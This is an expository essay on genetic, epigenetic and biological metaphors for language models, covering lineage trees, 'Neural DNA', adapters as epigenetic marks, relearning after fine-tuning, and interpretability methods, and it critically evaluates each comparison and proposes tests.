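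People and programs also filter text before it reaches the next model, and filtering can help. In Riis's simulations, agents choose each word by looking several words ahead. When they published typical text, patterns longer than a simple model's memory disappeared. Some of this structure survived when publication favored such patterns, and the amount, 2.57 bits by Riis's measure, was stable over 40 generations. A comparable filter for computer code might publish only programs that pass their tests, but later models would then train on fewer failed attempts, which are useful for learning to debug.

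An experimenter could tell drift from selection by starting 20 loops from the same data and comparing what each one loses. Drift should make different loops lose different rare words, and larger samples should reduce the losses. Selection should make the loops lose the same things regardless of sample size.

### Inbreeding without recessive genes

Commentators often call training on model output "inbreeding", sometimes with a joke about the Habsburgs. The term is reasonable if it refers only to the loss of variety. Geneticists measure inbreeding by the chance that two copies of a gene descend from the same ancestral copy, and in the word model this chance is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵗ after t generations.

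The joke, however, is about inbreeding depression, the poor health of offspring whose parents are closely related. This depends largely on harmful recessive alleles. A recessive allele causes harm only if both of an animal's copies of the gene are that version. If its frequency is q, the share of affected offspring is

q² + Fq(1 − q)

where F is the chance that the offspring's two copies descend from the same ancestral copy. For unrelated parents F is close to 0, and for first cousins it is 1/16. With q = 0.01, the risk is 1 in 10,000 for the children of unrelated parents and about 7 in 10,000 for the children of first cousins. The harmful allele has not become any more common. The cousins' children are just more likely to have two copies.

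A neural network has one set of weights, so it has no second copy to mask a harmful weight. Model collapse also differs from inbreeding because the training data lose variants or shift in one direction.

Inbreeding depression and drift both predict recovery after a cross, so recovery alone can't distinguish them. In animals, mating with an unrelated line often restores health at once, because the new partner's working alleles mask the harmful ones. Under drift, a cross restores lost diversity. If two separate lines have each fallen to 37% of their original diversity, they have usually lost different words, and a half-and-half mixture of their texts has an expected diversity of (37% + 100%)/2, or about 68%. A model trained on the mixture could therefore improve without any masking. To support inbreeding depression, an experiment would have to show that the harmful features were still present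 but inactive after the cross, and that they returned when the mixed line bred with itself.

### Family trees from answers

Biologists infer ancestry from inherited differences, and the same methods can show which models are related. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) treats each model as a population, each prompt as a gene and each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) as an allele. If a model continues "I" with "like" in 80% of trials and "prefer" in 20%, those percentages are its allele frequencies for that gene.

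PhyloLM compares two models with a measure that Masatoshi Nei introduced for populations. If P₁ and P₂ are the frequencies in the two models, then

S = ΣP₁P₂ / √(ΣP₁² × ΣP₂²)

and the distance is −ln S, with the sums running over all prompts and tokens. Suppose that a second model gives 60% and 40% for the same two words. S is then 0.94 and the distance is 0.06. A third model that gives 10% and 90% is at a distance of 1.06 from the first. Outside genetics, S is known as cosine similarity, a standard way to compare two lists of numbers.

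The neighbour-joining algorithm then builds a tree from the distances. It repeatedly joins the pair that is closest after adjusting for each model's distances to all the others. Yax and colleagues found that 128 prompts with 32 answers each balanced cost and precision well. Some models split words into pieces differently, so the program compares only the first four characters of each answer.

PhyloLM tested its method on a known family of models descended from Mistral 7B. With mathematics prompts, the method correctly reconstructed the tree of the family's five latest members. Five models can form 105 trees if the position of the common ancestor counts, so a correct result was unlikely to occur by chance. With code prompts, the method got the branches right but put the ancestor in the wrong place. This is good evidence for the method, though it comes from one small family.

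The method also sorted most of the 111 open and 45 closed models into their known families. But it placed some models with no common ancestor close together, including members of the OPT, Pythia and Falcon families. The researchers note that these were trained on versions of the same web collection. The distance therefore measures resemblance, which can come from shared data as well as shared weights. Because the distance between two models is the same in both directions, it cannot by itself show which one is the parent.

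Biological trees usually place living species at the tips and extinct ancestors at the branching points. Among models, the ancestor is often still in use. Neighbour joining puts every model at a tip, so Mistral 7B appears alongside its own descendants, and Yax and colleagues warn against reading such trees in the usual way. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes instead that the collection includes every model in the tree. Neither assumption is quite right for a public site, where some ancestors are present and others are private or deleted. Merged models also do not fit on a tree, because they have two parents.

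Human siblings share about half of their DNA by descent, while a grandparent and grandchild share about a quarter. If each model has only one parent, however, two siblings are as far apart as a grandparent and grandchild, at two rounds of fine-tuning. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) relies on this when it uses the similarity between sibling language models to estimate the similarity between grandparent and grandchild.

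PhyloLM's distances also predicted scores on standard tests. For model families not used to fit the predictions, the average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.68. The predictions are useful because the queries need only about a tenth as much text as one large test. The correlation doesn't confirm the ancestry, though, since models that give similar answers would probably get similar scores whatever their history.

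*LLM DNA* compares whole answers instead of four characters. It collects answers to 600 prompts, converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compresses the lists with a random projection. Its tree of models broadly follows the order of release and the change from one main network design to another. Checking the tree this way is a weaker test than checking it against recorded parents, because unrelated models released at about the same time often have similar data and designs.

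*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* instead traces ancestry through the declared parents of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, and finds that models in the same family share more traits than unrelated models. The families also change in consistent directions. Licences tend to become more permissive, multilingual support gives way to English only, and documentation gets shorter and relies more on templates. The study calls these changes directional drift, but they are not drift in the genetic sense. Since the ancestry is self-reported, the study cannot measure how accurately it could be inferred. Its records could be used to test methods like PhyloLM if someone first checked a sample of them.

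### Neural DNA

In *Neural Genomics of AI Foundation Models*, Amitava Das (2025) proposes "Neural DNA", or nDNA, as a hidden genome that records a model's ancestry, mutations and inherited traits. nDNA consists of three measurements of a model's internal activity as text passes through its layers.

Let h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on be the lists of numbers that represent this activity after each layer. The measure called spectral curvature is

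κ = ‖h₍ₗ₊₁₎ − 2h₍ₗ₎ + h₍ₗ₋₁₎‖

where l is the layer and the double bars mean the length of the resulting list. It is the size of the change between one step and the next. If the activity moves by the same amount in the same direction twice, κ is 0. If it moves one unit right and then one unit up, κ is about 1.4. But if it moves one unit right and then two more units right, κ is 1 although the path is straight, so "acceleration" would be a more accurate name.

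"Thermodynamic length", L, measures how sensitive a layer's predictions are to the weights. It is the sum, over a chosen collection of texts, of the squared norm of the gradient of each text's log probability with respect to the weights. Doubling the number of similar texts would double L, so two models can only be compared on the same collection. Das also gives the formula for a true path length, which is a different quantity.

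The "belief vector", v, is the average direction in which a small change to a layer's activity would most increase the probability of the output. The average covers texts chosen to represent a culture, a language or a subject. The overall score combines the three:

nDNA = Σ ω × κ × L × ‖v‖

The sum runs over the layers, and ω is the weight given to each one. Das allows the user to set these weights equally, choose them by hand or tune them to a benchmark. Someone who tuned them after seeing which models were related could make the score look better than it is. The single score also discards information, since a high κ with a low L can give the same result as the reverse. Das also uses the separate values for each layer, which keep more of that information.

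Das has a reasonable motive for looking at activity instead of weights. Reordering a network's units doesn't change the lengths of these lists, so a measure based on activity could detect similar networks that a direct comparison of weights would miss.

However, the measures depend on the description more than Das claims. Many language models, including Llama, rescale their internal activity to a standard size before each calculation. A programmer can therefore double the weights that write to this activity, which doubles the curvature but leaves every output essentially unchanged.

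Das supports the proposal with a table of example values for 11 layers and with curves for Llama on four kinds of task. Curvature ranges from about 0.012 to 0.03 on question answering and from 0.005 to 0.04 on reasoning, so the ranges overlap. The curves suggest that the measurements respond to the type of text, which might make them useful for studying tasks. They provide no evidence about ancestry, because they do not compare parent models with their offspring. Das announces a comparison of 15 models and further work on merging, compression and collapse, but does not test nDNA on known family trees or against simpler measures such as PhyloLM's distance.

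Das regards the measurements' dependence on the text as a strength, and compares it to the way a liver cell and a nerve cell use the same genome differently. But the two cells differ in which genes are active, so the comparison counts against the name. If the measurements change between mathematics and dialogue while the weights stay fixed, they resemble gene activity more than a genome. The measurements also aren't copied from parent to child. Fine-tuning starts from a copy of the parent's weights, but the measurements have to be calculated again for each new model.

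The formulas would work just as well without the genetic vocabulary, as three statistics on how activity changes between layers. A developer could use them to see which layers fine-tuning had altered. The genetic terms matter for the stronger claims that these statistics are heritable, that they reveal ancestry, and that they describe a model's "genotype" as distinct from its behaviour. The paper doesn't provide the evidence from model families that these claims need.

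A direct test of nDNA would use at least 50 models with documented parents, plus unrelated models of the same size and design trained on similar data. Researchers would fix the layer weights in advance, then use nDNA to identify each model's true parent among several candidates. They would run PhyloLM and a plain comparison of weights on the same task. If nDNA did better, particularly after someone had reordered the units to defeat the comparison of weights, it would be a useful way to trace ancestry.

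## Epigenetics as a description of prompts, memory and adapters

Epigenetics is the study of differences like the one between Das's liver cell and nerve cell, which use different genes from the same DNA. The term appeals to people who write about language models because a model can also behave in very different ways while its weights stay the same. Whether a prompt, a memory file or an adapter resembles an epigenetic change depends on what the writer means by "epigenetic" and on how cells keep their identity.

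### Three meanings of "epigenetic"

The embryologist Conrad Waddington introduced the term "epigenetics" in the 1940s for the study of how genes and their products give rise to an organism. According to the gene regulation researchers Mark Ptashne and John Greally, he combined "genetics" with "epigenesis", an older word for the development of an embryo. Waddington argued that cells become different by using different genes rather than by losing or gaining them. In this sense, epigenetics covers most of development.

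Biologists now usually use the word more narrowly, for a lasting change in gene activity that cells pass on when they divide, with the DNA sequence unchanged. The best-known example is DNA methylation, in which an enzyme attaches a small chemical group, a methyl group, to the letter C in DNA. This usually turns nearby genes off. Other enzymes attach chemical groups to histones, the proteins that DNA winds around. Ptashne and Greally complain that people later took "epi-" to mean "above" and imagined an extra layer of information on top of the genes, which Waddington never proposed.

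"Epigenetic" has a third meaning in computing. *Born to Learn* (2017), a survey of networks that evolve, calls evolution, development and learning the "phylogenetic", "ontogenetic" and "epigenetic" dimensions of a system. Olah uses the word in a similar way, for fast learning within a lifetime. If "epigenetic" just means learned, all training is epigenetic by definition, and the comparison predicts nothing. Only the narrow biological definition specifies what has to stay the same and what has to last, so it is the one to test.

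### Marks or feedback

In *That's Not How Epigenetic Modifications Work* (2025), a LessWrong post, John Wentworth points to measurements suggesting that methyl groups on DNA typically come off and get replaced every few days. He concludes that any lasting change must depend on something other than the individual groups, and objects to the popular account, in which a methyl group stays on the DNA for years and the cell copies it at each division.

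Wentworth's alternative is feedback. Suppose proteins A and B suppress each other. The cell can settle into a state with a lot of A and little B, or the reverse. Either state can last for years, even though each molecule soon breaks down, because the cell keeps making new ones in the same proportions. Methyl groups can be part of such a loop without storing the memory by themselves.

To show the difference, he imagines an organism with 1,001 methylation sites, each of which pushes the cell towards type A or type B, with the majority deciding. Each site has a 5% chance of flipping in a given period. Without correction, about 44% of the sites are wrong after 20 periods, and the cell's type soon becomes almost random. If the cell instead resets every site to the majority after each period, only about 50 sites are wrong at any time. The cell then changes type only if at least 501 sites flip in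 the same period, which has a chance of less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰. Memory that depends on feedback therefore hardly fades, although it could in principle switch suddenly.

Ptashne and Greally had made a similar argument in 2016, in a reply to a *New Yorker* article about epigenetics. They give the main role to transcription factors, proteins that bind to particular DNA sequences and turn nearby genes on or off. Some transcription factors also turn on their own genes. When a cell divides, both daughter cells receive some of the protein, so the loop continues in each. The enzymes that mark histones cannot target a particular gene on their own, because they cannot distinguish one histone from another. Flies and worms develop normally without the enzymes for DNA methylation. Ptashne and Greally also cite Shinya Yamanaka's 2006 experiment, which turned adult mouse cells into stem cells by adding certain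 transcription factors. Those proteins also caused the marks to change.

The case that epigenetic marks can last is strongest for DNA methylation. In mammals, most methylation occurs where a C is followed by a G, and the opposite strand has the same two letters in reverse. After a cell copies its DNA, each double strand has an old strand with methyl groups and a new one without them. An enzyme recognises these half-marked sites and adds the missing groups. Salk Institute's *Epigenetic changes regulate gene expression, but what regulates epigenetics?* (2025) treats this restoration as established knowledge. A commenter whose laboratory measures methylation told Wentworth that one of the cited studies shows methylation declining slowly, over a week to more than a month, after researchers removed two of the enzymes that add methyl groups. Another commenter pointed to the inactive X chromosome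 in female mammals, which methylation helps to keep silent and which almost never switches back on in adults.

The Salk researchers' discovery partly supports both sides. They found that transcription factors in a small flowering weed bind to particular DNA sequences and direct methylation to new places nearby. When they disrupted those sequences, the process failed. A new pattern can therefore start with transcription factors, as Ptashne and Greally would expect, and then last because enzymes copy it. Ptashne and Greally's claim that there was no evidence for the copying of histone marks now looks too strong, since later experiments found that old histones with repressive marks tend to return close to their previous positions when a cell copies its DNA.

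Copying methylation is itself a small feedback loop, because the existing mark causes the next one. So the two sides disagree partly about how large the loop has to be, but on either view something has to keep renewing the marks.

A metaphor can carry a mistaken picture of its source into the comparison with AI. Someone who compares an adapter to a methyl group is probably thinking of the mark as a bookmark. That picture fits a computer file fairly well, since a file stays as it is until someone changes it, but it fits a cell poorly. If researchers set 5% of an adapter's weights to zero, nothing would restore them. The comparison also has trouble meeting Bartha's first condition for a good analogy, a clear connection inside the source. The argument that adapters store a model's memory because marks store a cell's fails if marks alone do not store a cell's memory.

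The corrected biology suggests a different counterpart, an agent that reads its notes at the start of each session and rewrites them at the end, as in the experiments with self-copying memory files. The content of the notes lasts because the agent keeps rewriting it, and one could test whether small errors get corrected or accumulate.

Biologists have also borrowed metaphors from AI. *When cells think* (Biganzoli and Bollati, 2025) describes gene regulation as a form of neuro-symbolic AI, which combines logical rules with neural networks. In this account, methylation at particular genes serves as the rules, acting as a "stable and inheritable" switch. An engineer who read the paper to learn about epigenetics would find the same disputed picture in AI terms.

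### Prompts, files and weights against the definition

Under the narrow definition, an epigenetic change must leave the underlying sequence unchanged, outlast its cause and be copied to descendants. Here the sequence is the base model's weights, and the cause is the instruction, event or training that produced the change. "Descendants" could mean new conversations with the same model or new models made from it. New conversations are more like dividing cells, because they all start from the same weights. In the table, "system prompt" means the instructions that an operator places before every conversation.

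| Change | Base weights unchanged? | Outlasts its cause? | Copied to descendants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes | No, its effect ends with the conversation | No |
| System prompt | Yes | No, the operator has to supply it each time | New conversations get it from the operator, but new models do not |
| Memory file | Yes | Yes, until someone edits or deletes it | Only if a program loads the file or someone copies it |
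| Separate adapter | Yes | Usually, but some programs reset it | Only if someone copies or loads it along with the base model |
| Full fine-tuning | No | Yes | Yes, in every copy of the new weights |

An ordinary prompt is clearly not epigenetic in the narrow sense. The system prompt can look more lasting than it is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent's next action as a random draw from

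π(action | s, c, h)

where π is the model, s is the system prompt, c is any text retrieved from memory and h is the recent history. All three reach the model as context. They differ only in what the surrounding software does with them afterwards. A system prompt is therefore more like a hormone that the body has to keep supplying. Oestrogen, for example, binds to a transcription factor and enables it to act on genes, and the direct effect stops when the hormone is gone.

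A memory file is closer to an epigenetic change than a prompt is, because it lasts beyond the conversation. But it is stored outside the model, so it is more like a diary that someone rereads every morning than a chemical change inside a cell.

The developer decides whether an adapter outlasts its cause. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), a study of how well models apply their understanding of other minds, trains an adapter for three steps in each episode and restores its starting values before the next episode. That adapter is about as temporary as a prompt, but another developer could keep the same adapter for years.

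None of these changes is inherited quite as methylation is. A dividing cell restores its methylation marks as part of copying its DNA, but an operator can copy a model's weights without copying the adapter or the memory file. Changes from full fine-tuning are copied with the weights, but they alter the weights themselves, which correspond to the DNA sequence in this metaphor, so "mutation" would be a better term.

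Some authors avoid these problems by claiming less. In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) applies the label "digital methylation" to retrieval, in which a program looks up documents and adds them to the context. Banu claims a correspondence between the interfaces of cells and agents, meaning the outputs a component can give and the inputs it can then accept, but not a shared mechanism. This may help with software design, but two components can have the same interface even if one stores its state for a second and the other for a decade. The label therefore does not imply that retrieved text lasts or is inherited.

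### When a mark becomes part of the sequence

An adapter leaves the base weights unchanged only while it stays separate from them. For an input x, a layer with base weights W and adapter BA computes Wx + BAx, which equals (W + BA)x. A developer can therefore add BA to W, save the result as a single matrix and discard the adapter. The outputs stay the same, apart from rounding.

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and write the rows of each matrix in brackets:

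W = [2, 0], [0, 1]

BA = [0, 0.5], [0, 0]

W′ = [2, 0.5], [0, 1]

Someone who has only W′ cannot tell whether the 0.5 came from an adapter or from the original training, because the same W′ could be a base model with no adapter or a different base with a different adapter. Someone who also has W can subtract it from W′ to recover BA. By contrast, biologists can detect a methyl group without an unmethylated copy of the DNA for comparison, because the group is chemically distinct.

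Developers routinely merge adapters into a model's base weights. alphagenome-pytorch, a software library for a model of DNA, offers merging so that the adapter adds no extra computation when the model runs. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) trains in two stages, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. If the two stages need adapters with different inner widths, it merges the first adapter into the base weights and attaches a new one. In epigenetic terms, merging turns the change from the first stage from a mark into part of the sequence, without altering what the model does.

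Keeping the adapter separate also lets a user adjust its strength, because the layer can use W + αBA, where α is a number the user sets. Setting α to 0 restores the original model exactly, which makes the adapter more reversible than most changes in a cell. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), an essay on language models' overuse of emphatic self-correction, tests an adapter that reduces this overuse at five settings from 0 (off) to 1 (full strength). It cautions that large values of α can have irregular effects, so the settings need checking.

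Biology has one way to turn an epigenetic mark into a change in DNA sequence. A methylated C is chemically unstable and sometimes turns into a T, which is why the pair CG is unusually rare in human DNA. But the mutation replaces the mark and may have a quite different effect. Merging an adapter into a model's weights leaves the model's behavior unchanged, so the distinction between mark and sequence depends only on how the model is stored.

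### Algorithms with "methylation" built in

A few researchers have built epigenetic ideas into search algorithms. Running each algorithm with and without those ideas could show whether the biology adds anything.

Dilmi, Azzag and Lebbah (2023), in *Epigenetics Algorithms*, start from a genetic algorithm. They convert each candidate solution, or "chromosome", into a list of numbers v. A neural network using an attention-like formula calculates a second list, a, from the same chromosome. "Methylation" then consists of multiplying the two lists position by position:

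oᵢ = aᵢ × vᵢ

A large aᵢ strengthens the number at that position, and a value near 0 silences it. A second part of the network turns the result into a solution, and the program trains the whole network to improve the scores.

This leaves out the central fact of epigenetics, which is that cells with the same DNA, such as a liver cell and a nerve cell, can carry different marks. The network calculates a from the chromosome, so two identical chromosomes in the same generation always get the same marks. In one version, the network gives each chromosome several lists of marks, and different lists can lead to different solutions. Dilmi and colleagues compare this to identical twins. Even in this version, the offspring do not inherit their parents' marks, because the network calculates new ones.

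They tested the method on two functions of two variables, each with several peaks. It found the highest peak with all 1,000 combinations of settings, even when the starting population was placed near a lower one. They claim to improve on a plain genetic algorithm but give no results for one. The task may also be too easy to show a difference between methods. In the run they describe, a population of 128 candidates reached the top in the sixteenth generation, after about 2,048 evaluations. The part of the highest peak that rises above the second-highest covers roughly 0.25% of the search area, so 2,048 random points would have about a 99% chance of landing there at least once.

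*ELENA* (Kriuk, Sulamanidze and Kriuk, 2025) addresses harder problems, including the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. Each city in a candidate tour has three "epigenetic tags": its resistance to mutation, its tendency to stay with its neighbours during crossover, and a score for past success. The program tries to improve the tour by reversing part of it. If this works, the program raises the mutation resistance and success score by a fixed step; otherwise, it lowers them.

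ELENA's tags control how likely each position is to change without altering what the position does. Gene silencing instead alters what a gene does and leaves its sequence alone. Methylation also makes a cytosine more likely to mutate, while a high resistance tag makes a change less likely. The tags are therefore an adjustable mutation rate for each position, and evolutionary algorithms have adjusted their own mutation rates for decades.

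ELENA's tours across five maps, with 10 to 200 cities, had a total length of 31.15, compared with 32.08 for LKH-3, a leading specialised program, and 37.41 for Concorde. The comparison is hard to trust, because Concorde is designed to find the shortest possible tour and prove that no shorter one exists. Yet with only 10 cities, its tour had a length of 3.122, while ELENA and three simpler methods found one of 2.903. Perhaps the researchers stopped Concorde early, or gave it coordinates that it rounded to whole numbers.

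The choice of settings also favoured ELENA. Kriuk and colleagues tried nine combinations of population size and mutation rate, and ELENA's figures in the comparison are identical to those from the best combination. Its average total across all nine was 31.90, and using that average reduces its lead over LKH-3 from 0.93 to 0.18. Two of the nine combinations did worse than LKH-3.

Most importantly, ELENA was never run without the tags, so its results could instead come from its tour-reversing search, its several separate populations or the exchanges between them. A fair test would compare ELENA with a version whose tags are frozen at their starting values, giving both the same number of evaluations. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) defines adaptive systems by how few settings people have to choose for them. By that standard, the tags should replace hand-tuning, but ELENA still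 has a hand-set threshold for stable segments, a fixed schedule for exchanges and a chosen step size.

*Decomposing Evolutionary Mixture-of-LoRA Architectures* (Kumaresan, 2026) shows what such a test can reveal. Its system puts 16 adapters on a model with about 150 million weights. The adapters compete, and mutated copies of the best replace the worst. Before an adapter is removed, part of its weights goes to a similar one. The system also has a new router, which chooses the adapters for each piece of text.

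Kumaresan tested these parts separately. The new router reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by about 4%. Adding death, inheritance and mutation then raised it by nearly 3%. The complete system was about 1.5% better than the original, a difference that could be due to chance. The model was small and each version had only three runs, so other designs might do better. But someone who compared only the complete system with the original would have credited evolution with an improvement that came from the router.

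### Silenced or deleted abilities

The most substantive prediction of the epigenetic comparison is that an ability that disappears during fine-tuning should still be in the weights and return after a little training. A skin cell similarly keeps the genes it does not use, and Yamanaka's experiment showed that a few proteins can bring many of them back into use.

Lost abilities often return quickly. In 2023 Samyak Jain and colleagues fine-tuned small models on artificial tasks and found that training usually put a thin "wrapper" around an existing ability, and that a little more training could revive the ability. Research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular information, has had similar results. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger reported in 2024 that when they retrained such models on some of the forgotten facts, the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on *other*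 forgotten facts. The retraining could not have taught them those facts, so the information must still have been in the weights.

Models respond differently to training on information they never learned. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from a model's original training data, and the model resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on such text. This result provides a baseline for judging how quickly a model relearns information.

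The usual explanation of forgetting in machine learning mentions no silencing. *NeuroSynth* (2026), which proposes a brain-inspired remedy, states it in a sentence: training on a new task overwrites weights that earlier behaviour needed. A well-known countermeasure, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the training error:

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of a weight after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, using images of handwritten digits that were rotated or had their pixels scrambled. The penalty greatly reduced forgetting and slightly slowed the learning of new tasks. This result fits the overwriting explanation, but it does not exclude silencing, because a penalty on changing important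 weights would also make it harder to train an "off switch" into them.

Overwriting can explain quick relearning too. Suppose that an ability depends on one weight having the right value, and that each training step removes 10% of the remaining error. A new network that starts with an error of 10 needs 66 steps to bring it down to 0.01. If fine-tuning has moved a trained network's weight only 0.1 away from the right value, that network needs 22 steps. It has no hidden copy of the old value, but it relearns in a third as many steps because it starts closer.

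This simple version does not explain why retraining on some facts restores others. But if fine-tuning made one small change that affects the answers to many questions, undoing the change for some of them will undo it for the rest. "Silenced" is a reasonable short description of this, but a shared change to the weights explains it without a counterpart to methylation.

A separate adapter changes a model's behavior without overwriting its original weights. HackerNoon's *Does LoRA fine tuning help AI models forget less*, a repost of a research paper, reports that Llama 2 models trained through adapters learned less and forgot less than models with all their weights trained. The two methods seemed to lie on the same trade-off curve between learning and forgetting, though adapters sometimes did better on code. Any ability that a model loses through a separate adapter is silenced in the strictest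 sense, because removing the adapter restores it in full.

Even so, the speed of relearning cannot distinguish an epigenetic mark from a changed DNA sequence. Suppose one model has weights W with an adapter BA attached (the "epigenetic" change), and a copy has the adapter merged into its weights, giving W′ = W + BA (the "genetic" change). The lost ability is then retrained by adjusting W in the first model and W′ in the second, while BA stays fixed. The gradient depends only on the sum W + BA, which is the same in both models. With the same data and settings, and no penalty on the size of the weights, every training step is identical and the ability returns at the same rate. Fast recovery is therefore not evidence for the epigenetic comparison.

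Researchers could test whether ordinary fine-tuning mostly switches abilities off or gradually destroys them. They could fine-tune copies of one model on a new task for 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps, then measure how much training each copy needs to recover an old ability. The baseline would be the training needed by a model of the same design that never had the ability. If fine-tuning only switches the ability off, the training needed to recover it should level off once the ability is gone. If fine-tuning keeps overwriting the weights behind the ability, recovery should take more training after each longer run and approach the baseline.

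## Biological explanations in interpretability and claims that cannot fail

Behaviour alone may not show whether fine-tuning has silenced an ability or overwritten it, because the difference lies inside the network. Interpretability researchers work on such questions by tracing how a network produces its behaviour, and some of them describe this work as a kind of biology. Critics, including several in the field, worry that this work produces explanations that no result could contradict. Biological words can make such explanations sound better established than they are.

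### Anthropic's microscope

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compare training to evolution because both are simple procedures with intricate results. They also compare their tools to a microscope and features to cells, but warn against taking the cell comparison too literally because features, unlike cells, are not well defined.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Most of the model's neurons do several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a stand-in for part of it, with 30 million features that are mostly inactive and often have a recognisable meaning. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph showing which features strengthened or weakened others on the way to the answer. They grouped related features by hand and named each group.

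One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph contained a two-step route from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct route from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph describes the stand-in, the researchers checked it on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and switched on "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This test could have failed, because a model that had only memorised the pair Dallas and Austin would not be expected to give that answer.

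Another result contradicted the researchers' expectation that the model would choose a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line. When they asked for a rhyme to a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

Some checks in this method cannot fail. When Lindsey and colleagues alter a group of features, they hold the activity up to a chosen layer at the altered values, so the effects on features before that layer must match the graph's direct connections. They point this out and rely mainly on changes in the model's answers as evidence. They also fixed the names and groups before measuring the effects, though they did not register their hypotheses in advance.

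They also report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes. The stand-in reproduces the original model imperfectly and copies its attention patterns without explaining them. Finding no dangerous reasoning in a model would be only weak evidence of safety, because the method could easily have missed some.

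The prediction of "Sacramento" came from the graph and would have been the same without any mention of biology. The researchers mostly borrow a way of working from biology, in which they describe an unfamiliar system closely before they have a theory of it. They also borrow one specific pattern, which systems biologists call a coherent feedforward loop and which is common in gene regulation. The direct and indirect routes from Dallas to Austin form such a loop. In cells, one version of it responds only to lasting signals. A language model passes each token through its layers once, so the pattern presumably does something else there.

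### Names that promise too much

In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics". He wrote that a programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is assuming something they have yet to show. He suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could be convinced that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

In 2018, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt found the same habit in machine learning papers, which used terms such as "thought vectors" and "consciousness prior". Such a name outlasts the paper that introduced it, because later authors must either adopt it or confuse readers by changing it. Lipton and Steinhardt did not want to ban these comparisons, and they praised the dropout paper for keeping its remarks on sexual reproduction in a section marked as motivation.

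McDermott's renaming also works on biological terms. If Das had called Neural DNA "statistic 12", readers would not assume that fine-tuned models inherit it.

Still, nobody can find their way around 30 million features by number, and a name does little harm if someone can show that it is wrong. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI found a way to test names on a large scale. They had GPT-4 describe each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, then use only that description to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to other text. Just over 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or more, where 1 is perfect. Most of the descriptions therefore predicted the neurons' behavior poorly, however sensible they sounded.

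### Intuition in place of a test

Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos argued more broadly in 2020 that interpretability researchers rely too much on explanations that look right, and seldom state what would show an explanation to be wrong.

One of their examples was the neuron that responds mainly to a single class of image, such as cats. The intuitive idea that such a neuron helps the network to recognise cats can be tested, and two studies found evidence against it. Morcos and other colleagues reported in 2018 that deleting these selective neurons did no more damage than deleting others. In separate work, Leavitt and Morcos trained image networks with a penalty on selectivity, and could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 in one network without any loss of accuracy.

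Defenders of exploratory work can answer that it supplies the hypotheses to test. Lindsey and colleagues expect that, as models become more complex, thinking of the right hypothesis will often be harder than testing it. Leavitt and Morcos would not disagree, since they wanted intuition as a starting point. The dispute is about when a hypothesis counts as a finding. A sensible rule would be to choose the features on one set of prompts and test the explanation on another, so that a graph drawn for Dallas also has to predict what happens with cities that weren't used to draw it.

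### Video games on a microprocessor

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording asked in 2017 whether the methods of neuroscience could explain a system that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

Jonas and Kording disabled a microprocessor's transistors one at a time while it ran video games. Disabling some of them stopped only one of the games, from which a researcher could wrongly conclude that the processor has a "Donkey Kong transistor". These transistors belong to general-purpose parts, such as the circuit that adds two numbers, and one game happened to depend on them in a way that the others did not. The activity of some transistors also tracked the brightness of the screen, but this revealed little about their function. The analyses found plenty of structure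 but did not explain how the processor works.

Interpretability researchers often follow the same procedure. They delete a part, watch the behaviour and name the part after what went wrong. They have an advantage over neuroscientists, because they can set any value inside a network and repeat an experiment exactly. Someone with that access to the processor could feed chosen numbers into the adding circuit and read off their sums. The three games were arguably a poor choice of experiment. The processor is also less like a brain than a trained network is, because its designers left little redundancy in it.

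Even with these replies, researchers still need to test a method on a system whose workings are known. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues made this possible for language models with Tracr, which converts a short, readable program into the weights of a network. An interpretability method should be able to recover the program from the weights. Failure would be a serious reason to doubt the method, though success would not guarantee much about ordinary models, whose weights are messier.

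### The dead salmon and the 85 circuits

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon that appeared to respond. The researchers had tested thousands of spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI, in which a method gives a plausible explanation of a network whose weights are random. In one experiment, the language model BERT processed 1,000 sentences from film reviews. At each layer, a simple classifier, called a probe, learned to tell positive from negative reviews using only the model's internal activity. The probes did better than chance at every layer. But probes also worked on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and the results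 from the trained model were not statistically distinguishable from these at any layer. Presumably, words such as "awful" remain detectable after random processing.

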